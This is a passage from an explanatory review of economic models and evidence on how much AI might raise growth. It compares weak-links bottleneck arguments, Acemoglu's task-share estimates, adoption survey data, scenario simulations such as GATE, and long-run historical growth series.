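The value of σ comes from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. Jones and Tonetti cite Sebastian Gechert and colleagues' (2022) review of many such studies, which supports an average of 0.3. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021) found 0.5 to 0.7, and Alwyn Young (2025) found 0.4 to 0.5.

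These estimates are again for capital and labour rather than for tasks, and Jones and Tonetti argue that σ for tasks must be lower. When wages rise, a firm can use less of the tasks that people do, or it can give some of those tasks to machines. The studies capture both responses, while σ covers only the first. This is a sound reason to treat the estimates as an upper limit, but a limit of 0.7 still allows a wide range of values. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the gain from unlimited cognitive work from 19 to 50 percent.

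It is harder to know whether σ would stay low once firms reorganise around AI. A supermarket with cheap robots to stock its shelves may still need cashiers, who limit how many customers it can serve. But the owner could redesign the shop to charge customers automatically as they leave. Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks, so it would treat this redesign as automating the task of taking payment. That speeds up automation but leaves σ unchanged.

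A low σ therefore does not rule out fast growth. It means that the tasks still done by humans hold the economy back more, but only until they are automated. The simulations take the automation rate from decades in which firms reorganised around tractors, assembly lines and computers. Firms might reorganise faster around a technology that can do many kinds of tasks, and the historical estimates cannot show whether they would.

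Firms have had decades to reorganise around computers, and a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have grown as it became cheaper. In US private business, that share rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. This is good evidence that other inputs remained scarce even after a long adjustment, although those computers could do a much narrower range of work than AI might.

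### Whether AI would change the model's parameters

Some critics accept the weak-links logic but doubt that parameters estimated from past data will hold. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a response to the January draft, Coey (2026) observes that little in the model is specific to AI and that an economist could have built it ten years ago.

Coey first suggests that research would concentrate on the bottlenecks. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines across all tasks. In practice, a task that holds back the whole economy becomes expensive, which gives inventors a strong reason to work on it. But they have always had that reason, so the historical automation rate already reflects their efforts. The objection therefore holds only if AI makes such research more productive than it used to be. Coey thinks it might, because AI can help scientists find and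 combine earlier work, but he calls the evidence so far anecdotal.

He also proposes adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI. This changes the model less than it appears to, because its machines can already take over any task they do cheaply enough. Digital workers would speed up automation, but they wouldn't help with tasks such as rewiring a house.

A more serious gap is that the model assigns each task either to machines or to people, so it leaves out people who do the bottleneck tasks with AI's help. An electrician with an AI assistant might finish the same job in half the time, which would ease the bottleneck without automating the work. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year at the tasks they keep, a figure they chose by judgement to fit the low historical estimates. If AI raised that rate to 3 percent, human work would hold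 growth back much less. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such extensions is far easier than modelling them.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor disputes the timetable more directly, arguing that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. Bayesian Investor predicts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti instead expect people to keep some jobs for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom or caring for a confused patient at night.

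The post's main evidence is AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests, which it predicts will carry over to physical work. As the post notes, the historical data stop between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. But the prediction about physical work most needs evidence. Jones points out that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years to develop since a well-known desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

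Capable robots would not remove every weak link either. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that AI cannot create land or natural resources, and that organisations and governments may adapt slowly. Bayesian Investor also expects limits after 2030, mainly from energy. The elasticity would still determine how much those shortages slow growth, and would stop mattering only if the economy could expand everything else as easily as it builds robots.

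The two sides disagree less about theory than about how quickly machines will be able to do the last human tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which a singularity can occur despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti find the same in their fast simulation, where income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

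### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that the capabilities of AI are exploding and that growth theory allows output to explode too. They still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. In their view, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

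1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest in order to produce it.
4. AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

Weak links matter most for the first assumption, and recent evidence from software shows the problem. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity far more than it raised software releases. That fits a process in which people still have to decide what to build, check that it works and get it to customers. The comparison has limits, because the number of releases is a poor measure of software quality, and firms may need time to reorganise around code that is easier to produce.

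As incomes rise, people might buy more of what machines cannot make, which would reduce the fast-growing part's share of the economy. Growth also depends on investment, because even a fully automated economy grows only as fast as it builds new machines.

Cyber incidents could hold back growth under the weak-links argument, because if every task is essential, damage to one can halt the rest. Jones concludes that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers sooner, for example if someone used a powerful AI system to hack the financial system. A single attack would lower output but need not reduce growth for long. Attacks would keep growth out of double digits for a decade only if they were frequent or if fear of them slowed AI adoption.

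The research assumption is stronger than double-digit growth requires, because automating all production could be enough in the models that Trammell and Korinek review. The list is therefore most convincing if automation is only partial, so that multiplying workers cannot provide all the growth and better technology has to supply the rest.

Moll and Imas suggest growth of 4 to 5 percent a year as a more reasonable baseline, though not as a forecast. They have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. When Jones and Tonetti extend the past pattern of automation, growth is only about 2.5 percent a year half a century from now. In their model, growth reaches 4 to 5 percent early only if machines throughout the economy start to improve as fast as computers have. By that standard, even the middle position of Moll and Imas implies that AI will break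 with the historical pattern of automation.

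## The case that AI will add a little to growth, as earlier technologies did

Many economists expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and computers did, and to add a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth while it spreads. Some base this view on how much work AI can make cheaper, and others on how slowly firms and institutions have absorbed earlier inventions.

### Multiplying tasks by savings

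The best-known low estimate, from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), relies on Hulten's theorem. Under the theorem, an economy's TFP rises by the affected tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average cost saving on them. Similarly, if deliveries make up a tenth of a bakery's costs and a new van makes them 20 percent cheaper, the bakery saves 2 percent overall.

To find the share, Acemoglu began with a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had the language model GPT-4 rate 19,265 work tasks by how much of each one AI could affect. He counted a task only if AI could affect more than half of its activities, and weighted occupations by their total wages. By this count, AI could affect 20 percent of the economy.

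Firms will not use AI everywhere they could, because it sometimes costs more than it saves. Maja Svanberg and colleagues had studied this for computer vision, which is software that interprets images, and found that using it would pay for 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu had no such figure for other kinds of AI, so he applied this one to all of them. The affected share of the economy is then

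0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent

The savings come from two experiments. Office workers with access to ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster, and customer service staff with an AI assistant worked about 14 percent faster. The average is 27 percent. But labour makes up only 53.5 percent of costs in the industries concerned, so the total saving is

0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4 percent

Multiplying the two results gives the gain in TFP over ten years:

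0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66 percent

That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The working paper used a labour share of 57 percent and estimated a gain of 0.71 percent, which is why both figures circulate. Acemoglu estimates that GDP would end up 0.9 to 1.6 percent higher once firms also invest in more equipment.

Acemoglu thinks even this estimate is probably too high. The experiments tested work that AI can learn easily because the result is easy to check. Other work depends on many circumstances and has no clear measure of success. He assumes that such work makes up about a quarter of the tasks AI could affect, and that AI saves about a quarter as much on it as on the easier work. These assumptions lower the ten-year gain to 0.53 percent.

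He expects only modest changes in how income is distributed. The tasks AI affects are spread fairly evenly across groups of workers, so it should increase inequality less than earlier automation did. But he expects AI to widen the gap between income from capital and income from work.

### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula and got a result ten times as large.

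| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy that AI could affect | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| Part of that share where using AI pays | 23 percent | 50 percent |
| Saving on labour costs | 27 percent | 40 percent |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5 percent | 57 percent |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

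The top row accounts for almost half of the difference. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from a study that rated jobs by the abilities they require instead of the tasks they involve. This figure is less reliable than Acemoglu's because a job can rely on abilities that AI has and still include many tasks that AI cannot do.

Aghion and Bunel have the stronger argument on the second row, because a ten-year forecast should not hold the price of AI constant. They point out that the 23 percent reflects what AI cost at the time of the study. If computing becomes 22 percent cheaper every year, AI would be cost-effective for about half of the tasks within ten years. Acemoglu replies that chips are only part of the cost of an AI system, which also needs programmers and data. When he assumes that costs fall faster, his estimated ten-year gain rises to only 0.9 percent.

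To estimate savings, Aghion and Bunel include a third experiment, in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 56 percent faster. For customer service staff, they use the gain of about 25 percent reached after a few months instead of the average gain of 14 percent. Using the lowest and highest inputs they consider reasonable, they estimate that AI adds between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to growth.

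Apart from labour's share of costs, these inputs describe early systems. The writers used ChatGPT-3.5, and the programmers' assistant ran on a version of GPT-3. Newer systems can do longer pieces of work with less help, so they can save more on each task and affect more tasks. Because Acemoglu counts a task as zero until AI can affect more than half of it, modest progress could push many tasks over that threshold at once. Falling costs per task also increase the share of affected tasks where using AI is profitable. Better AI does not directly change labour's share of costs, which describes industries.

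Economists still disagree about how much the inputs have changed. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares both sets of inputs with those in a 2026 paper by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues. Their most cautious scenario has nearly the same inputs as Acemoglu's, but they expect the gain within six years instead of ten. In their extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it in 60 percent of cases, and it cuts costs by more than half. TFP growth then rises by about 2.1 points a year until 2030.

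### Where the formula stops working

Hulten's theorem is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate only for small changes. It ignores what happens when people and money move between tasks in response to lower costs. The table compares the formula with a full calculation for a task that accounts for a tenth of all costs, using two values of the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Both cases assume that labour can move freely between tasks.

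| Fall in the task's cost | Gain by the formula | Full gain, elasticity 0.5 | Full gain, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2 percent | 2.1 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 90 percent | 9 percent | 15 percent | 90 percent |

The formula works well when AI makes the task a fifth cheaper, but when the task becomes almost free, the gain depends mainly on the elasticity, which the formula leaves out. Acemoglu's result therefore shows that modest savings on a small part of the economy add little to growth. It cannot show that machines able to do most jobs would also add little, because his inputs exclude such machines.

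The formula also leaves out products that do not exist yet. Someone who used it in 1900 might have estimated the savings from faster steamships, but would have missed air travel. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, includes this caveat with its own estimate, which Cunningham lists at 0.15 points a year. Acemoglu agrees that new kinds of work could add more than savings on existing work. But he warns that some of them, such as deepfakes and manipulative advertising, could raise GDP while making people worse off. In his most speculative calculation, AI adds 2 percent to GDP but lowers welfare by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of consumption.

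Faster research is the most important omission. Acemoglu leaves it out because he considers large scientific advances from AI unlikely to matter within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also leave it out, and say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. They compare AI to calculus and to better methods of polishing glass, which opened up new areas of physics and biology. But they also note that a list of several million promising materials is of little use until someone tests them.

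### Why electric motors took decades to pay off

Even a technology that works well can take a long time to raise productivity. Aghion and Bunel retell the economic historian Paul David's account of how factories adopted electricity. In early factories, one large power source turned a long shaft that drove all the machines, so every machine had to stand near the shaft. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the power source but left the shaft and the machines where they were, so they gained little.

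The large gains came in the 1910s, about thirty years after the technology's invention, once each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line.

Aghion and Bunel base a second estimate on this history. As electricity spread in Europe, growth in output per hour rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent between 1921 and 1932, then fell to 1.4 percent. As computers and the internet spread in the United States, it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent, then fell to 1.0 percent. AI would add 1.3 points a year to growth if it matched the electricity wave, or 0.8 points if it matched the computer wave, until the whole economy had adopted it. Even the larger gain would bring US growth to only a little over 3 percent.

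They count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that the gains should begin within a few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would move the start of the gains to the early 2050s.

Productivity may even fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. The firm sells about 5 percent less, and its measured productivity drops because official statistics mostly do not count the redesign as output. Once all 100 people work in the new way, output rises above its old level. Acemoglu cites a 1997 paper in which Jeremy Greenwood and Mehmet Yorukoglu predict that the flat part of the curve lasts at least 20 years for digital technology.

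Because of the J-curve, weak productivity figures in AI's early years are not good evidence against a later boom, but they are not evidence for one either, since a technology that never raised productivity would produce the same figures at first.

### Institutions that change slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the same idea to AI in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. A laboratory develops a capability, and a company turns it into a product. People then have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to adapt to it. Better AI models mostly speed up the early steps. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later ones to stay slow even if AI keeps improving quickly. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says the transformation will take decades.

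One of their examples is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Prospect reports two more: hospital systems for predicting sepsis, which often failed in real use, and self-driving cars, which had to learn to handle rare events such as a box falling off a lorry.

Laws and professional rules slow the adoption of AI. In medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor point to malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices. Liability can make AI unprofitable even when it is nearly always right. Suppose a law firm saves $50 on every contract that AI drafts, but one in a thousand contains an additional mistake that costs $100,000. The mistakes cost an average of $100 per contract, so the firm is better off without AI. Where the law requires a licensed doctor to make a diagnosis, AI may save some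 of the doctor's time, but it cannot replace the doctor.

Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimate that such rules could shrink Europe's productivity gains from AI by over 30 percent, according to Cunningham's summary. They assume that regulation halves AI's reach in the tasks, occupations and industries it covers. Without the rules, those gains would be only about 1 percent over five years, so regulation would reduce output by roughly a third of a percent. If AI could do far more, the same rules would reduce output by far more, and the pressure to change them would grow.

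Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough in AI would not be evidence against their argument, which is about what happens after a breakthrough. This makes the argument hard to test early, because only widespread and productive use of AI would count against it. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

### How far AI has spread

Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17 to 20 percent of American businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Most businesses are small, and large ones are more likely to use it. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the bureau's figures up to October 2026 and shows that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49.

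*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses additional questions from the same survey, shows that firms using AI tend to be larger. Around the start of 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI, and they employed 32 percent of workers. Of those firms, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales.

Other surveys find that AI use is much wider, but shallow. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. People were using AI in 69 percent of the firms. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Even if AI doubled what they achieved in that time, they would get less than 4 percent more done.

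Nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three, or nearly half a point a year. That is about seven times Acemoglu's estimate and somewhat below Aghion and Bunel's, but the comparison is rough because the executives were predicting productivity at their own firms rather than national TFP.

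### Whether AI could spread faster than electricity

There are good reasons to think AI will not need thirty years. A factory owner had to buy motors, rewire the building and move the machines, whereas an office worker can open a chatbot on a computer the firm already owns. AI might also help with its own installation, for example by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records or training staff.

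The evidence for low costs is fairly good. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of business owners who had completed the bank's training programme. Of those who used AI, 73 percent used free tools or spent less than $100 a month. This figure excludes the time owners spend learning to use the tools and the data centres that AI companies have to build.

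AI use is also growing quickly. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) finds that the share of firms using AI grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. The Census Bureau then broadened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, so newer figures do not continue that series. The share of workers using generative AI for work rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 41 percent in November 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026).

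Far fewer businesses have reorganised around AI than use it. In the Goldman Sachs survey, use rose from 56 percent in 2024 to 86 percent in 2026, but The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that only 15 percent of the businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations. The respondents were graduates of a business training programme, who are probably keener on new tools than most owners, so the national figures are likely to be lower. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that one of the old delays is gone, because companies can now release new AI capabilities to everyone at once. They think this has made adoption only slightly faster, because people still have to change how they work.

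The idea that AI can install itself has less support. Coding tools are the most promising route, but only 19 percent of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey had adopted them, and 12 percent had custom-built systems. Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them put AI to use. If AI could already do most of that work, OpenAI would have less reason to send people.

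Faster adoption would bring the gains forward without making them larger. The 6.8 percent gain that Aghion and Bunel estimate would add about 0.2 points to annual growth if spread over thirty years, 0.7 points over ten, and 1.3 points over five. Even the top of their range, a gain of 12.4 percent, would add about 2.4 points a year over five years. US growth would then be between 4 and 5 percent for those five years, not counting the effect of any extra investment, and would fall back afterwards unless AI kept improving or sped up research.

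## Simulations of the coming decade under different assumptions

Acemoglu's formula gives a small result or one ten times as large, depending on the inputs. Two newer models simulate a whole economy over time and let users change the assumptions to help show which ones produce a large effect.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030. It keeps the main idea of the weak-links model, which Jones co-wrote, and sets the elasticity between tasks at 0.5. Anthropic, which develops and sells the AI model Claude, published the work through the Anthropic Institute in September 2026. The company has a commercial interest in how powerful people expect AI to become, and one of the model's starting values comes from its records of how people use Claude. Korinek and colleagues call their three scenarios illustrations and attach no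 probabilities to them.

### Five inputs and three economies

The model has separate inputs for which tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, how much it lowers their cost, whether it helps or replaces workers, and how much new work its spread creates for people. For example, lawyers might use AI to review 40 of every 100 contracts, and each of those reviews might cost 36 percent less. The new work could include checking the AI's reviews.

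| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Cost saving each time | 26 percent | 36 percent | 55 percent |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

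All three scenarios start in mid-2026, when AI affects 14 percent of tasks and people use it for a tenth of that work, or about 1.4 percent of all work. By the start of 2030, that share reaches 4 percent in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one.

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32 percent |
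| GDP growth over the last twelve months | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Labour share (60 percent without AI) | 59 percent | 56 percent | 45 percent |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7 percent | +2.1 percent | +9.7 percent |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +34 percent |
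| Unemployment (3.8 percent without AI) | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

The first three inputs are each only two to three times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but they multiply together, which is the main reason the gain in GDP is 20 times as large.

The last two inputs also matter. The next table shows the results of the model's published equations for mixed cases, assuming displaced workers find new jobs immediately.

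| Gain in GDP by 2030 | AI replaces workers as in the modest scenario | AI replaces workers as in the extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Modest reach, use and savings | 1.6 percent | 3.5 percent |
| Extreme reach, use and savings | 24 percent | 43 percent |

Replacing workers raises output more than helping them does, because a machine does the old job and the worker can do another. But many displaced workers would spend months looking for that other job, which reduces the gain in the extreme scenario from 43 percent to 32 percent.

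The extreme scenario also assumes an enormous investment boom. In early 2030, its capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. The model's economy normally has capital worth about three and a half years of GDP, so the extra capital is worth about two years of GDP, or some $65 trillion, and is built in less than four years. Korinek and colleagues do not model the saving that would pay for it. They assume that capital responds to higher returns more strongly than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, arguing that investors around the world can finance computing equipment and that firms can build it in a year or two. If capital responds only a third as strongly, the gain in GDP falls to 21 percent, and average wages end up 9 percent lower than without AI. Even that version requires extra capital worth more than a year of GDP.

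### Who gains in the extreme scenario

Cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62 percent of American workers. In the extreme scenario, these occupations lose more than a fifth of their jobs by 2030, and 18 percent of the people from them are unemployed. Electricians and care workers do much better, because demand for their work grows with the economy and AI does none of it.

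Whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. If wages fall freely, their pay drops by 42 percent and hardly anyone stays unemployed. If wages barely move, 24 percent of cognitive workers have no job. The gain in GDP changes much less, from 37 percent in the first case to 29 percent in the second.

Total income from work ends up almost exactly what it would have been without AI, so nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that compensating cognitive workers for their losses would cost about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. The money would be available, but they note that compensating people for technological change on this scale has no precedent.

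### Whether growth of 15 percent would last

Growth might stay at 15 percent after 2030, but the model is also consistent with a one-time rise in output that is steepest around that year.

The share of tasks that AI affects and the frequency of its use both follow S-shaped curves, which start slowly, speed up and level off. In the extreme scenario, AI's share of the economy's work jumps from about 17 to 30 percent during 2029. If the same curves continued, it would reach 42 percent at the start of 2031, 51 percent in 2032 and 57 percent in 2033. It would level off just above 62 percent, when AI does all cognitive work. After that, growth could come only from greater savings on tasks AI already does, and weak links would make those savings worth less and less.

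This extension cannot settle the question either, because the levelling off is an assumption. It occurs because the model has no capable robots, and Korinek and colleagues give their absence as the main reason for stopping in 2030. Robots could start a second wave of automation, in physical work, just as the first faded.

Faster research could also keep growth high, but it has very little effect in this model. Research spending is a fixed share of GDP on any given date, so AI increases it only by making the economy larger. In the extreme scenario, this makes the stock of ideas 10 percent larger after several decades, but only 0.6 percent larger by 2030. New ideas do not improve AI in the model, and any gains from self-improving AI are part of the cost savings that Korinek and colleagues choose for each scenario. They think their figure for the effect of research is probably too low. A separate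 2026 model by Davidson, Korinek and others does let new ideas improve AI.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that the economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about the scenarios. Some considered the extreme one a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

The modest scenario passes none of the three tests for a different economy. In the substantial scenario, GDP gains about four extra years of ordinary growth, which leaves the economy at a familiar size, but its structure starts to shift. The labour share falls by about four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. The extreme scenario clearly passes the test of structure. Its economy is 40 percent larger than in mid-2026, a gain that would take 17 years at 2 percent growth, and it would soon pass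 any reasonable test of size if it kept growing. The scenario leaves open whether growth has entered a new regime.

### An economy that buys its own automation

In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, AI improves along a path that the user chooses. Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, makes the economy pay for the improvement. *GATE* (2025) describes a loop with four steps:

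1. The economy invests part of its output in chips and in research on better chips and software.
2. Some of the resulting computing power trains larger AI systems, which can do more kinds of tasks.
3. The rest runs "digital workers", copies of those systems that do the tasks.
4. The digital workers raise output, and the economy invests part of the increase in more computing.

The model's boldest assumption is in the second step. Once AI systems pass a starting threshold, every tenfold increase in training compute, adjusted for better software, makes the same additional share of tasks automatable, until AI can do everything. Nothing else matters in the model, so nursing and plumbing become automatable in the same way as bookkeeping, without any robots.

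GATE includes some constraints that slow growth. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so tasks that still need people limit how much automating the others raises output. Chips lose about 30 percent of their value a year, and the cost of adding computing capacity rises steeply with the pace of expansion. The model also limits how much heat the planet's computers can give off.

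Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the standard settings, world growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Explosive growth, meaning more than 30 percent a year, requires AI to automate 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They then added three obstacles to the simulation: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers who never find other work. Growth was still 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks.

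These growth rates depend on how fast automation proceeds as well as how far it has gone. With an elasticity of 0.6, even unlimited digital workers in 30 percent of tasks would multiply the economy's total labour input by at most about 2.5, assuming that all the displaced people moved to the remaining tasks. Output could rise by the same factor if buildings and equipment kept pace. Growth of 20 percent a year would use up that gain in five years. If automating those tasks took twenty years, growth from this gain would average less than 5 percent a year. GATE produces much higher growth because its economy invests so heavily that automation takes only a few years.

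### Twenty-five trillion dollars in the first year

For 2025, the first year of the simulation, GATE's best plan was to invest $25 trillion in AI, or 24 percent of world output. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, says that even 10 percent of world output would be about fifty times the actual level at the time, and calls the model's immediate jump to about 20 percent unrealistic.

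The model produces this result because a single planner, rather than investors, makes every decision. The planner acts for the good of one typical household and knows in advance that enough computing will automate all work. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating their jobs a few years sooner is worth an enormous amount today. Real investors do not know whether full automation is possible, and a company that pays for a breakthrough may see its competitors copy it.

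The economist Ben Golub, whose review Epoch AI published, praised the model but objected to several of these choices. He wanted it to include taxes, subsidies and other forces that move actual investment away from the planner's choice. Those forces could also raise investment, since companies racing to dominate a market may spend too much. He also called the assumptions about the cost of expanding computing controversial. He thought that letting the relationship between people and AI evolve was the change most likely to alter the predictions. An AI system that makes an experienced worker more valuable today might supervise or replace the same worker later, but GATE keeps the elasticity between tasks fixed.

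Potlogea and Ho tried to close the gap between the investment GATE predicts and actual investment. When they assumed that investors are uncertain and that developers capture only part of the value they create, predicted first-year investment fell from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, still far above the real figure. They suggest other explanations, including fear of regulation and the cost of robots, but cannot say which matters most. They conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI, but accept that investors may see flaws in the model. The possibility of flaws deserves more weight than they give it, because investment is the part of GATE that could be checked immediately, and the prediction was far too high. The same spending produces GATE's forecast of 23 percent world growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

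Epoch AI likewise advises users to trust the general dynamics more than the numbers, and does not present the results as its own forecasts. GATE is also not independent support for the earlier case for explosive growth, because Erdil started the project and Besiroglu coordinated it.

### Where the two models differ

| Assumption | Korinek and colleagues | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | United States, to 2030 | World, until full automation |
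| What makes AI better | Paths that the user chooses | Investment in computing and research |
| Work AI can eventually do | All cognitive work | All work, without robots |
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.5 | About 0.6 |
| Investment | Rises with the return on capital | A planner with foresight chooses it |
| Displaced workers | Search for jobs, often for months | Move at once, or never as an option |
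| New tasks for people | Up to 50 for every 100 automated | None |
| Technological progress outside AI | Continues at the usual pace | None |

The two models' results are closer than their headline figures when compared at similar levels of automation. When AI has a part in about 30 percent of work, growth is 15 percent in the extreme American scenario and above 20 percent in GATE's standard version. With its extra obstacles, GATE gives 12 percent at a somewhat higher level of automation. The comparison is rough because one model covers a country and the other the world, and some of the AI use in the American scenario only assists people. Still, both produce double-digit growth well before full automation, provided that AI takes over roughly a third of all work within a few years. Neither is good evidence that it will, because the American scenario takes the speed of automation as an input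 and GATE derives it from investment far above what anyone has made.

GATE's simulated economy quickly meets the size criterion, because at 12 percent annual growth it doubles in about six years. Its structure also changes, with a fifth or more of world output going into AI. But the model cannot show how income would be divided between workers and owners, because it has only one household, which receives all the income.

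GATE projects a bigger change in growth regime than the American scenarios do. Its growth rate keeps rising as automation spreads, and after full automation only land, heat or the limits of chip design slow it down. This result assumes that enough computing power will automate physical work as well as cognitive work. If it automated only cognitive work, the physical work still done by people would limit growth, and the surge would fade much as it would in the American model.

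## What the long record of growth says about changes of regime

In GATE, the economy grows faster as it gets larger. The actual world economy seems to have done much the same for most of the past ten thousand years. Then growth in output per person in the richest countries settled at a nearly constant rate. If the long acceleration was one continuous process, a further rise in growth would resume an old pattern. If growth instead jumped once or twice for particular reasons, history is a much weaker guide to when it might jump again.

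### Estimating ten thousand years of output

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) compiles a series of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, in 1990 dollars. The starting value is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, an estimate of income at bare subsistence. The table shows four dates from the series, with growth rates calculated from them.

| Date | World output | Average growth per year since the date above | Time to double at that rate |
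|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | $1.6 billion | | |
| 1820 | $741 billion | 0.05 percent | 1,300 years |
| 2000 | about $37 trillion | 2.2 percent | 32 years |
| 2019 | $74 trillion | 3.7 percent | 19 years |

Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence, so world output grew mainly because the population grew. The early output figures are therefore mostly population figures. Historians derive these population figures from sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and from estimates of how many people a given kind of farming could feed.

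Roodman relied on the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person, which cover the years 1 and 1000 and various dates from 1500 on. Between those dates, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. That assumption is probably wrong for the Black Death. Historians think Europeans who survived the plague became richer, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400.

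Estimates of past population may contain large errors. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind the post, cites error margins from a population database built for climate research: 5 percent either way for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. Different population histories rarely disagree by more than 30 percent, but this is weak reassurance because their authors have largely copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

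### Growth that rises with size

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a simple explanation for the acceleration. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. A small equation captures the result:

growth rate = s × Y^B

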